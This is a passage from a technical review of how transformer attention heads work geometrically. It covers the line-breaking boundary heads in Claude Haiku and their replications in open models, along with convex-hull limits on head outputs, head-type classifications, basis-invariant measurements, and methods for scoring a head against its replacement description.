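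is the number of characters remaining. The score peaks when r = 5, whatever the width. For a count of 42 and a width of 50, the query lies at 94 degrees and the key at 100, so the score is cos 6° = 0.995. Without the turn it would be cos 16° = 0.961. Turning the queries by 20 degrees instead would move the peak to r = 10.

We would get the same scores by rotating the keys back by 10 degrees instead of rotating the queries, so only the rotation of one curve relative to the other is meaningful. This QK matrix also has two equal singular values, so the sketch should state the plane and the angle instead of a list of direction pairs.

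On a curve with more waves, the matrix has to turn each wave's plane by a different amount, 10 degrees for the first and 20 for the second in this example. Gurnee and colleagues point out that most rippled curves have no matrix that slides them along themselves. Such a matrix does exist for curves built from waves, and Haiku's counting curve is close to one of these. Waves accounted for at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which capture as much variance as that many directions can.

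In Haiku they identified what they call a boundary head, which detects the approaching end of a line. They multiplied the count probes by the head's W_Q and the width probes by its W_K, then compared every count with every width. The 2026 archival edition of the paper gives the values. In the residual stream, the probes for count i and width k matched best when i = k, but the highest cosine was only about 0.25. After multiplication by the head's matrices, the highest cosines were close to 1, at widths slightly above the count. The matrices of a random head from the same layer produced almost no structure.

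Some caution is needed with these cosines because, unlike the scores, they depend on the choice of basis, and a probe's direction can differ from the vector that enters the head. However, Gurnee and colleagues also measured the boundary heads' attention to real newlines, and it peaked at particular numbers of characters remaining, as they had expected from the weights.

### Why the model uses several boundary heads

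Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads at several layers, each with a different offset. The circle example shows what the extra heads add. Take one head that peaks at 5 characters remaining and another that peaks at 11. Suppose each multiplies its cosine by 50, and all the other tokens in the text together compete like a single key with a score of 48. The attention on the newline is then:

| Characters remaining | Head that peaks at 5 | Head that peaks at 11 |
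|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 17 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| 23 | under 0.01 | 0.09 |

The head that peaks at 11 gives the newline a weight of 0.71 at both 5 and 17 characters remaining, so the two cases can't be told apart from its output. They can be told apart from the output of the other head, whose weight is 0.88 in one case and 0.09 in the other. Each head is also imprecise near its peak, where the cosine is flat. The weight of the head that peaks at 11 hardly changes between 10 and 12 characters remaining, but it falls from 0.71 to 0.52 between 17 and 19.

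Gurnee and colleagues found the same ambiguity in Haiku, where one boundary head alone would give similar outputs at 5 and 17 characters remaining. That head's output varies most between 0 and 10 characters and again between 15 and 20. A second head covers 10 to 20, and a third covers 5 to 15. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, as we would expect from the formula. If the newline contributes one fixed value and the other tokens contribute a roughly constant average, changing the attention weight only moves the output along the segment between them. The sum of the three heads' outputs traces a curve in two dimensions with evenly spaced points. Gurnee and colleagues say that after finding one such head, they correctly predicted that there had to be others.

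Later in the model, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. In 91% of comparisons on real text, this boundary ranked a position that needed a newline above one that didn't.

### Checks on the line-breaking account

The random head is a useful control because it shows that the alignment doesn't come from the probes alone. But it is only one head, and a comparison with every head in the layer would show how unusual the boundary heads are.

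Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the residual stream's component in the six-dimensional counting subspace at one early layer, and did the same with a random subspace of equal dimension. Removing the counting subspace increased the loss strongly only when the next token was a newline. The random subspace is a fairly weak control, since six random directions in a large residual stream will usually contain little of the activity. The difference between newlines and other tokens is more convincing, because general damage to the model would have raised the loss on ordinary words too. A subspace can also hold unrelated features, but Gurnee and colleagues consider this less likely here because the count is active on nearly every token.

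The researchers also tested substitution on the aluminum sentence. At the last two tokens, in three adjacent early layers, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for another count. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar substitution in the two-dimensional space for characters remaining also controlled the newline prediction. This is stronger evidence than the ablation because the prediction moved in the direction the account requires. But both substitutions used a single sentence, and none of these interventions changed the rotation itself. One could turn a boundary head's queries by the equivalent of five more characters and check whether its attention to the newline peaks five characters earlier.

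The last check used misleading text. Early heads build the count by attending to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line and then spreading their attention over recent tokens. Five heads in layer 0 estimate the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of these heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in code diffs. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum sentence drew the heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction, even though the line's length stayed the same.

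They then tried 180 two-character sequences in the same positions. The newline, which originally had a probability of 0.79, remained the top prediction for most of them. A few sequences, mostly code symbols and separators such as ">>" and "||", lowered its probability substantially, and sequences that distracted the counting heads more tended to lower it more. The test takes the model outside its usual conditions and produces an error that only someone who knew the mechanism would look for. It tests the heads that build the count, so it provides no evidence about the offsets of the boundary heads.

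### What the method needs

The method works only if the researcher already knows which quantity to look for and can label it for every token. Character counts are ideal because a program can compute them and wrap text to any width. Politeness and the strength of an argument have no comparable label. Gurnee and colleagues say the approach takes a lot of researcher time and is hard to apply to concepts that nobody can express as a variable.

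They also report that their first attempt failed, although the variable was simple. They trained one-dimensional regression probes, didn't distinguish the count from the line width, and didn't expect the width to be present only on newline tokens. They learned what to look for from sparse features found without labels. Several questions remain open even in this well-studied case, including how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines and handles a next word made of several tokens.

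### Repeats in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the same geometry in other models. The broadest replication is T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which covers five model families. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents to 150 characters per line, fitted a linear probe at every layer, and applied principal component analysis to the averages at the layer where the probe fit best.

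| Model | Newline accuracy | Best layer | Linear probe R² | Variance of the averages in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% across the family | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across sizes | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

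Most of these models have a compact, ordered curve, but it appears in later layers than in Haiku, and never in the first two. GPT-2 doesn't predict the newlines well and has no clean curve. Its largest version does much worse than Pythia-410M. T-Tech attributes the gap mainly to training data, though the experiment doesn't vary the data separately. The table also confirms that the probe's fit is a poor guide to behaviour. Pythia-160M has a slightly better fit than Pythia-410M but little more than half its accuracy, and Gemma-3-4B has a low fit but belongs to a family that does the task well.

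T-Tech found that the curve turns clockwise in some models and anticlockwise in others, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and flipping one reverses the direction. T-Tech also found that the curve completes a turn in about 155 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. All the text had lines of at most 150 characters, so the period may reflect the range of counts in the experiment. Wrapping the text to 80 or 300 characters would test this. The study is correlational and doesn't examine boundary heads.

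Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, also found a helix at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, where three directions hold 96.8% of the variance of the averages. Removing those directions sharply increased the line-breaking error at every width they tested, while removing three random directions had little or no effect. So line breaking depends on something in that subspace.

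They then retrained the model in two ways, using small additions to the weights of its first six layers. Ordinary training on the text reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6. Training only the layer-5 vectors to lie on an ideal helix, without using the model's predictions, reduced it to 7.3. But when they copied the retrained model's helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Ordinary training also reduced the error more than training on the helix did, even though it barely improved how well the tokens fit the helix. It raised R² from 0.69 to 0.73, while training on the helix raised it to 0.93. A noisy helix therefore explains little of the original error. Much of that error occurs when the model has seen only one to three earlier lines, so inferring the width may be the harder problem.

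Todd and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on questions such as which month comes four months after June. Training the vectors for the month and the number of months towards ideal circles raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%. Training them towards evenly spaced points on a line raised it to only 60.5%, so the circular shape seems to help, at least in training. As before, copying the improved circles into the original model barely changed its accuracy, which reached 37.3%.

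Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested whether Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B also represent bracket depth, code indentation, table position and number size on such curves. The averages for bracket depth and table columns lay almost entirely along one direction, indentation needed two or three, and number size had no clear order. The bracket result is weaker than it sounds because, in Gemma-2-2B, depths 2 to 10 had nearly identical averages while depth 0 stood apart, and a single outlier can put most of the variance in one direction.

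They also gave each head a twist score, which is 1 minus the correlation between the distances separating the averages in the residual stream and the distances separating them after multiplication by W_Q. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, and 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. Qwen's high-scoring heads kept the indentation levels in order but scrambled the sizes of numbers. However, the score measures distortion, and a rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the head in the circle example, which sets an offset of five characters, would score zero. The score also ignores the keys, so it can't show that a head aligns one curve with another. Removing the relevant directions reduced the accuracy of Bassi and Tomar's probes far more than removing random ones, but they state that this doesn't show whether the model's own predictions depend on those directions.

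In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer on synthetic text with one fixed line width. The counting curve formed abruptly, just as the model began to predict line breaks correctly. Ablating the counting subspace had no effect early in training and became more harmful as the curve approached its final shape. With a single width, however, the model can learn one threshold for the count and doesn't need to compare two curves. None of these studies independently replicates the rotation by an offset, the most distinctive part of the account of Haiku.

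## Describing what a head selects and what it writes

As a boundary head's attention to the newline changes, its output moves along a line segment between the newline's value and the average value of the other tokens. This is one case of a rule that limits where any attention head's output can fall. We can use a similar argument about keys to find tokens that can never receive the most attention from a head.

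### The region a head's output falls in

Before the output matrix is applied, a head's output at position i is Σ_j A_ij v_j. The weights A_ij are positive and sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of the values v_j. The set of all weighted averages of some points is their convex hull, which is a segment for two points and a triangle for three. For example, values (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) with weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give an output of (1, 1), inside the triangle. Softmax never assigns a weight of exactly one when there are several tokens, so the output can approach a corner but not reach it.

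Because W_O is linear, it maps an average of the value vectors v_j to the same average of the vectors W_O v_j, so the head's output to the residual stream lies in the convex hull of the W_O v_j. Each head in a layer has its own hull, and the layer adds the heads' outputs. If one head can write any point on the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0), and another any point on the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1), their sum can fall anywhere in a 2 by 1 rectangle. This region is called the Minkowski sum of the two segments. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for any number of heads. The layer can reach the whole region only if every head can produce any weights independently of the others. Real heads probably fall well short of this, because they all compute their patterns from the same token vectors.

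Fel and colleagues also propose a much stronger hypothesis, that each token vector is a sum of points from a few convex regions, such as one for the kind of animal and one for depth in the scene. They tested it on DINOv2, a vision model that represents an image as a grid of patches, so none of their measurements come from a language model. They report three results, which they call preliminary:

- Straight lines between two token vectors leave the area where real tokens lie, while paths that hop between neighbouring tokens stay in it.
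- About ten landmark points per image reconstruct its tokens at least as well as a sparse autoencoder does.
- The landmarks that tokens use fall into groups.

The first result supports the hypothesis only weakly. A path that hops between real tokens stays near them by construction. A sum of convex regions is also convex, so a straight line between two points in it should stay inside it. The result therefore fits the hypothesis only if real tokens fill a small part of the region. All three results describe whole token vectors, so they don't show how much of its hull any single head uses.

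Under this hypothesis, a researcher cannot recover the separate regions from a layer's total output, because different sets of regions can have the same sum. The 2 by 1 rectangle, for example, is the sum of two segments but also of two identical 1 by 0.5 rectangles. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general, so researchers have to record each head's output before the layer adds them up.

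### Keys that can never have the top score

Suppose that one key is a weighted average of the others, k = Σ_m c_m k_m, where the c_m are at least zero and sum to one. For any query,

q · k = Σ_m c_m (q · k_m),

so its score is the same average of the other scores and cannot exceed the largest of them. With the earlier keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), a third key at (0.5, 0.5) scores 2.5 for the query (2, 3), between the other two scores of 2 and 3. Its attention weight has a ceiling too. Because the exponential function curves upwards, the weight of k is at most the same average of the other keys' weights. In this example, the third key can never receive more than a third of the attention, whatever the query.

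Williams (2024), in *Stolen Attention in Transformers*, named this the stolen attention effect. Demeter and colleagues had described the same problem in 2020 in the output layer of an older type of language model, where a word whose vector lies inside the hull of the others can never receive a high probability. Williams argues that attention is more prone to the problem than the output layer because each head works in a much smaller space. With fewer dimensions, it is harder for every key to stick out in some direction. Google's PaLM, for instance, had token vectors with 18,432 entries, but the vectors inside its heads had 256.

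In Williams's experiments on small language models, replacing the dot product with a variant of Euclidean distance improved results on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by 14.27%. Distance removes the hull's limit because a query placed exactly on a key is closer to it than to any other key. But the replacement also changes all the other scores, so the improvement does not show how much the limit had lowered results.

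A simple count shows when the effect is possible. In a head with 64 dimensions, up to 65 keys will all be corners of their hull unless they happen to line up in a special way. Longer texts can have keys inside the hull, and this becomes more likely if the keys occupy few dimensions, as they did in the small models that Gupta and colleagues trained. To test a particular key k_j, the researcher looks for a query that satisfies

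q · (k_j − k_m) ≥ 1 for every other key k_m.

These are the same inequalities as in the max-margin problem, and standard linear programming software can determine whether they have a solution. If they don't, the key can never have the strictly highest attention score.

If a solution exists, the key has the highest score for some query, but possibly not for any query that occurs in real text. If the head's real queries use only a few directions, a key that is a corner of the hull in 64 dimensions may lie inside it after the keys are projected onto those directions. The test is therefore more informative on the projected keys.

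### Why attention weights alone mislead

Token j adds A_ij v_j to the output, so its effect depends on the length of its value as well as on its weight. A token with weight 0.9 and a value of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a token with weight 0.1 and a value of length 2 adds one of length 0.2. An attention map shows only the weights, so it would make the first token look far more important.

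The most common case of this is the attention sink, usually the first token. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2026) measured the lengths of value vectors across the heads of open language models. The first token's value was much shorter than the others, whose lengths in most heads varied by only about 2 to 3% around their average. Attention weights therefore rank most tokens' contributions quite well, and the main error comes from the sink.

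When the text contains nothing relevant to a head, the head can write very little by putting most of its weight on a sink, a token with a short value. The sink can also cancel part of what the other tokens contribute. In their revised version, Mudarisov and colleagues found that the sink's value often points away from the values of the other tokens. Suppose the other tokens have an average value of (1, 0) and the sink's value is (−0.1, 0). With a weight of 0.8 on the sink, the others contribute 0.2 and the sink subtracts 0.08, which cancels 40% of their contribution and leaves 0.12. A short value can therefore matter when its weight is large, so a sketch should report the product of the weight and the value.

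### A head as a classifier of tokens

Mudarisov and colleagues treat a head as a classifier that selects some tokens and rejects the rest, and measure how well the two groups separate after scaling by attention. For one query, take the N tokens with the largest weights as the selected set. Let y_j = A_ij v_j be each token's contribution and let s be the sum of the selected contributions. For a ball of radius r around s,

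precision = (selected contributions in the ball) / (all contributions in the ball),

recall = (selected contributions in the ball) / N.

Precision and recall are computed at two radii. The first just reaches the farthest selected contribution, so recall is 1 and only precision can vary. The second stops just short of the nearest unselected contribution, so precision is 1 and only recall can vary.

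For example, suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their values have length one and all point the same way, and N = 2. The selected contributions are 0.6 and 0.3, and s is 0.9. The selected contributions lie 0.3 and 0.6 from s and the unselected one lies 0.8 away, so precision and recall are both 1. If the second value is reversed, the selected contributions become 0.6 and −0.3, and s is 0.3. They are still 0.3 and 0.6 from s, but the unselected one is only 0.2 away, so precision falls to 2/3 and recall to 0. Both measures are high when the selected contributions reinforce each other and low when they cancel.

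The first version of the paper, from February 2026, derived bounds on the average precision and recall. It assumed that all values except the sink's have the same length, that the cosine between two values decays exponentially with the distance between their positions, and that attention weights follow a fixed profile along the text. The error of the exponential law averaged about 9% and reached 25% in some heads. The revised version keeps the assumption about lengths but replaces the exponential law with upper and lower limits on the cosines.

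The revised bound counts inversions, which are pairs where an unselected contribution lies closer to s than a selected one. When the ball reaches the farthest selected contribution, every unselected contribution inside it creates at least one inversion. If at most K pairs could be inverted under the assumptions, then

precision ≥ N / (N + K) and recall ≥ 1 − K/N.

With N = 4 and K = 2, precision is at least 0.67 and recall is at least 0.5. But a text of 1,024 tokens has 4,080 pairs of a selected and an unselected token, and the recall bound becomes useless if as few as four of these pairs could be inverted. The cosine limits are supposed to hold for every pair, but Mudarisov and colleagues, who call the bound conservative, report 95th percentiles because outliers dominate the true maximum.

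The first version tested LLaMA-2-7B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, and the revision added LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-2B. Precision and recall are highest when N is small. As N grows, recall falls, while precision drops and then partly recovers. The high values at small N are partly an artifact of the method. When N is 1, s is the selected contribution itself, so both measures are normally perfect for any head. The revision addresses this by comparing each selected contribution with the sum of the other selected ones. The selected tokens still point in a more consistent direction than the unselected ones. But beyond the smallest values of N, at least one unselected contribution is usually closer to the sum than some selected one. The results therefore support the claim that the selected values share a direction, but not that they form a separate cluster.

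Separation is also much worse when the sink is among the selected tokens. Mudarisov and colleagues describe the drop as roughly a factor of two, but in their example, LLaMA-3.2-1B at N = 16, separation falls from about 0.6 to 0.15, a factor of four. They add that the two groups are not matched, so some of the gap may come from differences between heads that use the sink and heads that don't.

### Three types of head

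Both versions sort heads into retriever, mixer and reset heads, but the labels now have different definitions. In the first version, a retriever's output stayed near the current token's value, a mixer combined that value with relevant context, and a reset head added nearly perpendicular components. The revision uses a simpler rule that has no thresholds. For each query, it finds the token with the largest A_ij ‖v_j‖, and the most frequent winner decides the head's type. A retriever's usual winner is the current token, and a mixer's is the sink. All remaining heads are reset heads. The counts on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, are:

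| Model | Heads | Retriever | Mixer | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,024 | 6.5% | 19.9% | 73.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 512 | 11.1% | 60.0% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 6.0% | 41.1% | 52.9% |
| Gemma-2B | 144 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 448 | 17.2% | 50.7% | 32.1% |

On Wikipedia text, every share is within five percentage points of these, so the labels are stable for a given model. The names are poor guides to function, though. A "retriever" head mostly takes information from its own position. A head that always attends to the previous token would count as a reset head, even though it moves information from a precise location.

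Mudarisov and colleagues tested whether the types predict importance by removing heads and measuring how much the loss rose. In the first version, choosing heads by type beat random removal in all three models. In the revision, random removal does as well as choosing by type, or better, for Mistral-7B at intermediate levels of removal. Head 12 in the first layer of Gemma-7B distorted the original comparison. Removing it raises the loss by 79.78, while removing any other single head raises it by at most 1.68. Guessing evenly among the model's 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.5, so removing this head pushes the later layers far outside their normal range. They removed each head by setting its output to zero, and replacing the output with its average might have done less damage.

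### Small models with a known correct answer

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers on tasks where the model's predictions can be compared with exact correct probabilities, which language lacks. In the first task, each sequence uses a new random one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The model sees some input–output pairs and then predicts the output for a new input. After k − 1 pairs, the remaining 21 − k outputs are equally likely, so the correct distribution has an entropy of log₂(21 − k) bits. In the second task, a system moves at random among five hidden states and emits one of five symbols at each step. A standard recursive formula gives the exact probabilities.

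The fit is very close. On the mapping task, a model with 2.67 million parameters had an average entropy error of 0.003 bits, where the correct entropy runs from 4.3 bits down to 1. On the hidden-state task, a model of similar size had an error of 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 steps and 0.029 bits at 50 steps. Feed-forward networks of matching size were off by 1.85 bits on the mapping task and about 0.4 bits on the hidden-state task. Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full probability distributions, but two of their figures for the hidden-state task are inconsistent. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence they report, 0.00011 nats, implies an average total variation distance of at most about 0.007. They report a distance of 0.018, which is still a small error.

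However, a close fit is weak evidence of which geometry produces it. Mamba, which has no attention heads, had about half the error of a comparable transformer on the hidden-state task (0.024 against 0.049 bits). The two main claims about heads therefore need separate evidence.

The first claim is that the keys in the first layer are nearly perpendicular, which would give each input its own direction to look up. On the mapping task, the average absolute cosine between keys was 0.052. The reported value for random vectors in 192 dimensions was 0.082, but it should be √(2/(192π)), or about 0.058, so the keys were only about 10% below chance. On the hidden-state task, the keys averaged 0.061, above the 0.050 expected for 256 dimensions. The keys are nearly perpendicular, but so are random vectors of the same dimension. Agarwal and colleagues also removed heads one at a time and found that a single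 first-layer head mattered far more than any other. This shows that the head is needed, but it doesn't show that the angles between its keys matter.

The second claim is that values lie on a curve ordered by uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues projected attention outputs from the mapping model onto their main directions and coloured them by the correct entropy. After 100,000 training steps, the low-entropy points were bunched together. After 150,000, they lay along a smooth curve, and predictions had improved most at late positions, where entropy is low. This is part of the evidence that patterns settle before values.

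The points are attention outputs, which are weighted averages of values, so the curve does not show where the values lie. The caption also does not specify whether each point is the output of one head or of a whole layer. More seriously, inputs never repeat in the task as defined, so the correct entropy depends only on how many pairs the model has seen. A curve ordered by uncertainty is therefore also ordered by position in the sequence, and the plot cannot separate the two. The hidden-state task could separate them, because its sequences have different entropies at the same position, but the plotted curve comes from the mapping task. The group also reports this geometry in large language models, where only interventions can show whether it matters.

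### Which measurements survive a change of basis

A change of basis M inside the head leaves its behaviour unchanged, so a measurement of that behaviour should not depend on M.

The head types fail this test. Suppose a head gives equal weight to the sink, with value (0, 0.1), and to an earlier token, with value (1, 0), and that W_O is the identity. The earlier token makes the larger contribution, 0.5 against 0.05. If we divide the first entry of every value by 20 and have W_O multiply it by 20, the head writes the same output, but the contributions become 0.025 for the earlier token and 0.05 for the sink. The sink's contribution is now larger, so the head changes from a reset head to a mixer.

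| Description | Survives? | Version to use instead |
|---|---|---|
| A key lies inside the hull of the other keys | Yes | |
| Keys are nearly perpendicular | No | The scores of real queries with every key |
| The cosine between a query and a key is high | No | The gap between that key's score and the others |
| One value is shorter than another | No | The lengths of W_O v_j |
| The selected tokens have high precision and recall | No | The same measures on A_ij W_O v_j |
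| Head outputs lie on a curve in a certain order | The order does, the shape does not | The same plot after applying W_O |

M preserves hull membership because it turns a weighted average of keys into the same weighted average of the new keys. Adding the same vector to every key also preserves hull membership, but perpendicularity depends on the basis. If a head has 20 keys and none of them is a linear combination of the others, some change of basis makes them exactly perpendicular without changing any score. A simple fix for the value measurements is to use W_O v_j, the vector the model adds to the residual stream. Repeating the tests of Mudarisov and colleagues with these vectors would show how much their results depend on the basis.

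### Heads whose OV matrix nearly repeats itself

The OV matrix, W_O W_V, does not change with M at all, so descriptions built from it avoid this problem. Feng and Li (2026), in *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, report that in a few per cent of heads, applying this matrix twice gives nearly the same result as applying it once and rescaling. If T is the OV matrix, then

T² ≈ αT

for some number α. A matrix with T² = T exactly is called idempotent. One example is the map that sends (a, b) to (a + b, 0), since a second application changes nothing. The head reads along (1, 1) and writes along (1, 0), so the two directions don't have to be the same. The map that sends (a, b) to (−2a − 2b, 0) satisfies the looser equation with α = −2, and a second application reverses the direction.

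Since T² = W_O (W_V W_O) W_V, the equation holds exactly when W_V W_O = αI, provided both matrices have full rank. Applying the head's value matrix to the head's own output would then give the original value, scaled by α. A change of basis turns W_V W_O into M W_V W_O M⁻¹, which equals αI whenever W_V W_O does.

Feng and Li score each head by the squared cosine between T² and T, treated as vectors. They count a head as strong at 0.9 or above, which allows a relative error of up to about 32%. Across six models with 2.8 to 235 billion parameters, between 4.0% and 8.0% of heads were strong, 881 of 15,936 in total. In the three largest models, α was negative in 69 to 76% of the strong heads, so most of these strong heads are not simple copying heads.

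Low rank alone does not explain the result. When Feng and Li paired each head's W_O with the W_V of another head in the same layer, the median score was around 0.0001 and no pair reached 0.75. In a stricter test on all 7,304 heads of nine models, they kept each head's singular values and the subspaces it reads from and writes to, but scrambled how the one maps onto the other. The median score fell from 0.336 to 0.0001. The original median of 0.336 also shows that the strong heads are the top of a continuous range rather than a separate type. The exception is a head that uses a single direction. Its matrix satisfies the equation automatically unless it writes perpendicular to what it reads, so researchers should check how many directions a strong head uses.

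In many recent models, several heads share one value matrix. If heads 1 and 2 share W_V, and head 2 satisfies the equation with α₂, then T₁T₂ = α₂T₁ whatever head 1 writes. In seven such models, with α₂ fixed in advance, the predicted α₂T₁ accounted for 91 to 94% of the squared size of T₁T₂.

For a sketch, the finding describes where the head writes relative to where it reads. It does not identify the tokens involved or the effect on predictions. The model applies each head once per layer, so the forward pass never computes T², but Feng and Li applied T to real head outputs from four models. For the tenth of heads with the highest scores, T mostly preserved their direction, with median squared cosines of 0.84 to 0.89. Feng and Li state that this is not evidence that predictions depend on the property. The property could matter if a later head reads values in much the same way, because that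 head would recover what the earlier one moved.

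## Replacing a head with its description and scoring the result

A geometric description of a head implies an attention pattern for every input it covers. The most direct way to test the description is to implement it, replace the head with it, and measure how much the model's behavior changes. This is a harder test than inspecting a plot, because the replacement has to get the ordinary tokens right as well as the ones that stand out.

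### The procedure

1. Write the description as a function that returns queries and keys, scores, or a finished attention pattern. For example, the claim that a head matches query direction u_1 with key direction v_1 becomes s_ij = σ_1 (u_1 · x_i)(v_1 · x_j).
2. Set every free number, such as directions, cluster centres or thresholds, on one collection of texts, and then stop adjusting.
3. Run the original model on texts that played no part in step 2, and record the head's patterns and the model's predictions.
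4. Run the model again with the function in place of the head's queries, keys or pattern. Keep the head's own value and output matrices, and let the later layers recompute everything.
5. Compare the two runs.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with several simple replacements as baselines, and on texts that differ from the first collection in a known way.

The result depends on the replacement function's input. If the function reads the real residual stream vectors, it tests only the matching step, because the earlier layers have already computed those vectors. A function that reads only the text must also account for what the earlier layers do, which is much harder for a head deep in the model. Step 4 tests only what the head selects, so testing a claim about what it writes requires a separate replacement for the OV matrix.

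The texts in step 6 should differ from the fitting texts in one respect at a time, such as length, depth of nesting, programming language or a single inserted word. If the match fails, the researcher knows which difference caused the failure.

### Measuring the match

A common way to compare two attention patterns P and Q is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With M = ½(P + Q), the average of the two patterns, it is

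JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_j P_j log₂(P_j / M_j) + ½ Σ_j Q_j log₂(Q_j / M_j).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the head's attention pattern P and the description's pattern Q is 0 when the patterns are identical and 1 bit when they put their weight on entirely different tokens. The simpler Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_j P_j log(P_j / Q_j), is infinite whenever the description gives zero weight to a token that the head attends to, which always happens with a rule that puts all the weight on one token.

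Attention patterns can differ with little effect on the model's output, for example when two tokens have nearly the same value vector. The researcher therefore also counts how often the model's top next token stays the same, and measures the change in loss. These measures can disagree because the first compares the altered model with the original, while the loss compares each model with the real text. A replacement that corrects some of the model's mistakes lowers the loss, but it describes the head less accurately than one that reproduces them. Many papers report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so a 16% rise in perplexity is a rise of about 0.15 nats in loss.

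Measures of pattern match can also disagree with one another. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) tests rank-one approximations of attention heads, which keep a single direction pair, on held-out prompts. For head L17H24 of a Llama model, the scores on two datasets were:

| Measure | NQ2 | GEO |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the three most attended tokens | 75.2% | 82.9% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, in bits | 0.052 | 0.047 |
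| Regret | 0.006 | 0.020 |

Regret is the attention weight lost by choosing the approximation's top token instead of the head's. The approximation fits GEO better by the first two measures but NQ2 better by regret, so a researcher who picks the measure after seeing the scores can also pick the conclusion.

Even a close match between patterns is weak evidence that two systems work the same way. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares language models and finds strong agreement in which tokens they attend to, but much less in which tokens matter when removed.

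### A description that keeps one of two direction pairs

Suppose that a head's scores come from two direction pairs and the description keeps only the first. On input A, the first pair gives three keys the scores 3, 0 and 0, and the second pair adds 0, 1 and 0. On input B, the first pair gives 1, 0 and 0, and the second adds 0, 1.5 and 0. Leaving out the divisor √d, the patterns are:

| | Input A | Input B |
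|---|---|---|
| True scores | 3, 1, 0 | 1, 1.5, 0 |
| True pattern | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.33, 0.55, 0.12 |
| Described scores | 3, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Described pattern | 0.91, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 |
| Divergence of the description from the truth | 0.012 bits | 0.088 bits |
| Divergence of a uniform pattern from the truth | 0.216 bits | 0.056 bits |

On input A, replacing the head with its description moves 7% of the attention, and the first token remains the most attended. On input B, the replacement moves a third of the attention, and the most attended token changes from the second to the first. The regret is 0.55 − 0.33 = 0.22. A uniform pattern, which contains no information about the head, is closer to the head's actual pattern on input B than the description is.

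The missing pair is about as strong on input A as on input B. Omitting it does little harm on A because the first token's score is so high that differences among the other scores barely affect the softmax output. If 19 out of 20 test texts resembled A, the average divergence would be 0.016 bits, compared with 0.208 for the uniform pattern, and the description would look excellent. Researchers should therefore report how often the top token changes and how bad the worst cases are, as well as the average.

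### Choosing baselines

Some replacements that contain little information about a head score well. The weakest is the uniform pattern. A stronger one is the head's average pattern over many texts, which captures habits such as attending to the previous token but ignores the content of the text. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) reports that replacing heads with their average patterns halfway through training a 124-million-parameter model raised perplexity by only 0.77% for a quarter of the heads and 2.5% for half of them, averaged over three training seeds. The rest of the model could adapt during the remaining training, so replacing heads in a finished model would probably raise perplexity more. A description that scores no better than the average pattern has captured only habits that don't depend on the text.

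A description can score well while leaving out part of what a head does, especially if the head puts nearly all its weight on an attention sink. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) scores patterns by intersection over union, the sum of the smaller of each pair of weights divided by the sum of the larger. If a head gives the first token a weight w, the rule "attend only to the first token" scores w/(2 − w). For w = 0.9, the rule scores 0.82 but leaves out everything the head does with the other tenth of its attention.

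A random-head baseline scores a head against a description written for a different head, to check that the head's own description is specific to it. Hayes and colleagues asked a language model to write a Python program for each head of four models that would reproduce the head's attention pattern from the text. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, a program written for another head fitted better than the head's own, so the programs were mostly generic. The highest of many scores is partly luck, so a researcher who chooses the best program from a library should score it again on texts that were not used to choose it.

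Another version of this baseline gives heads a program from the wrong category, such as a syntactic one for a head that attends to the first token. This version is too easy to beat. When Hayes and colleagues tried it, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5 to 10% of heads replaced. Setting the heads' outputs to zero did less damage, so a description can beat this baseline and still be worse than no head at all.

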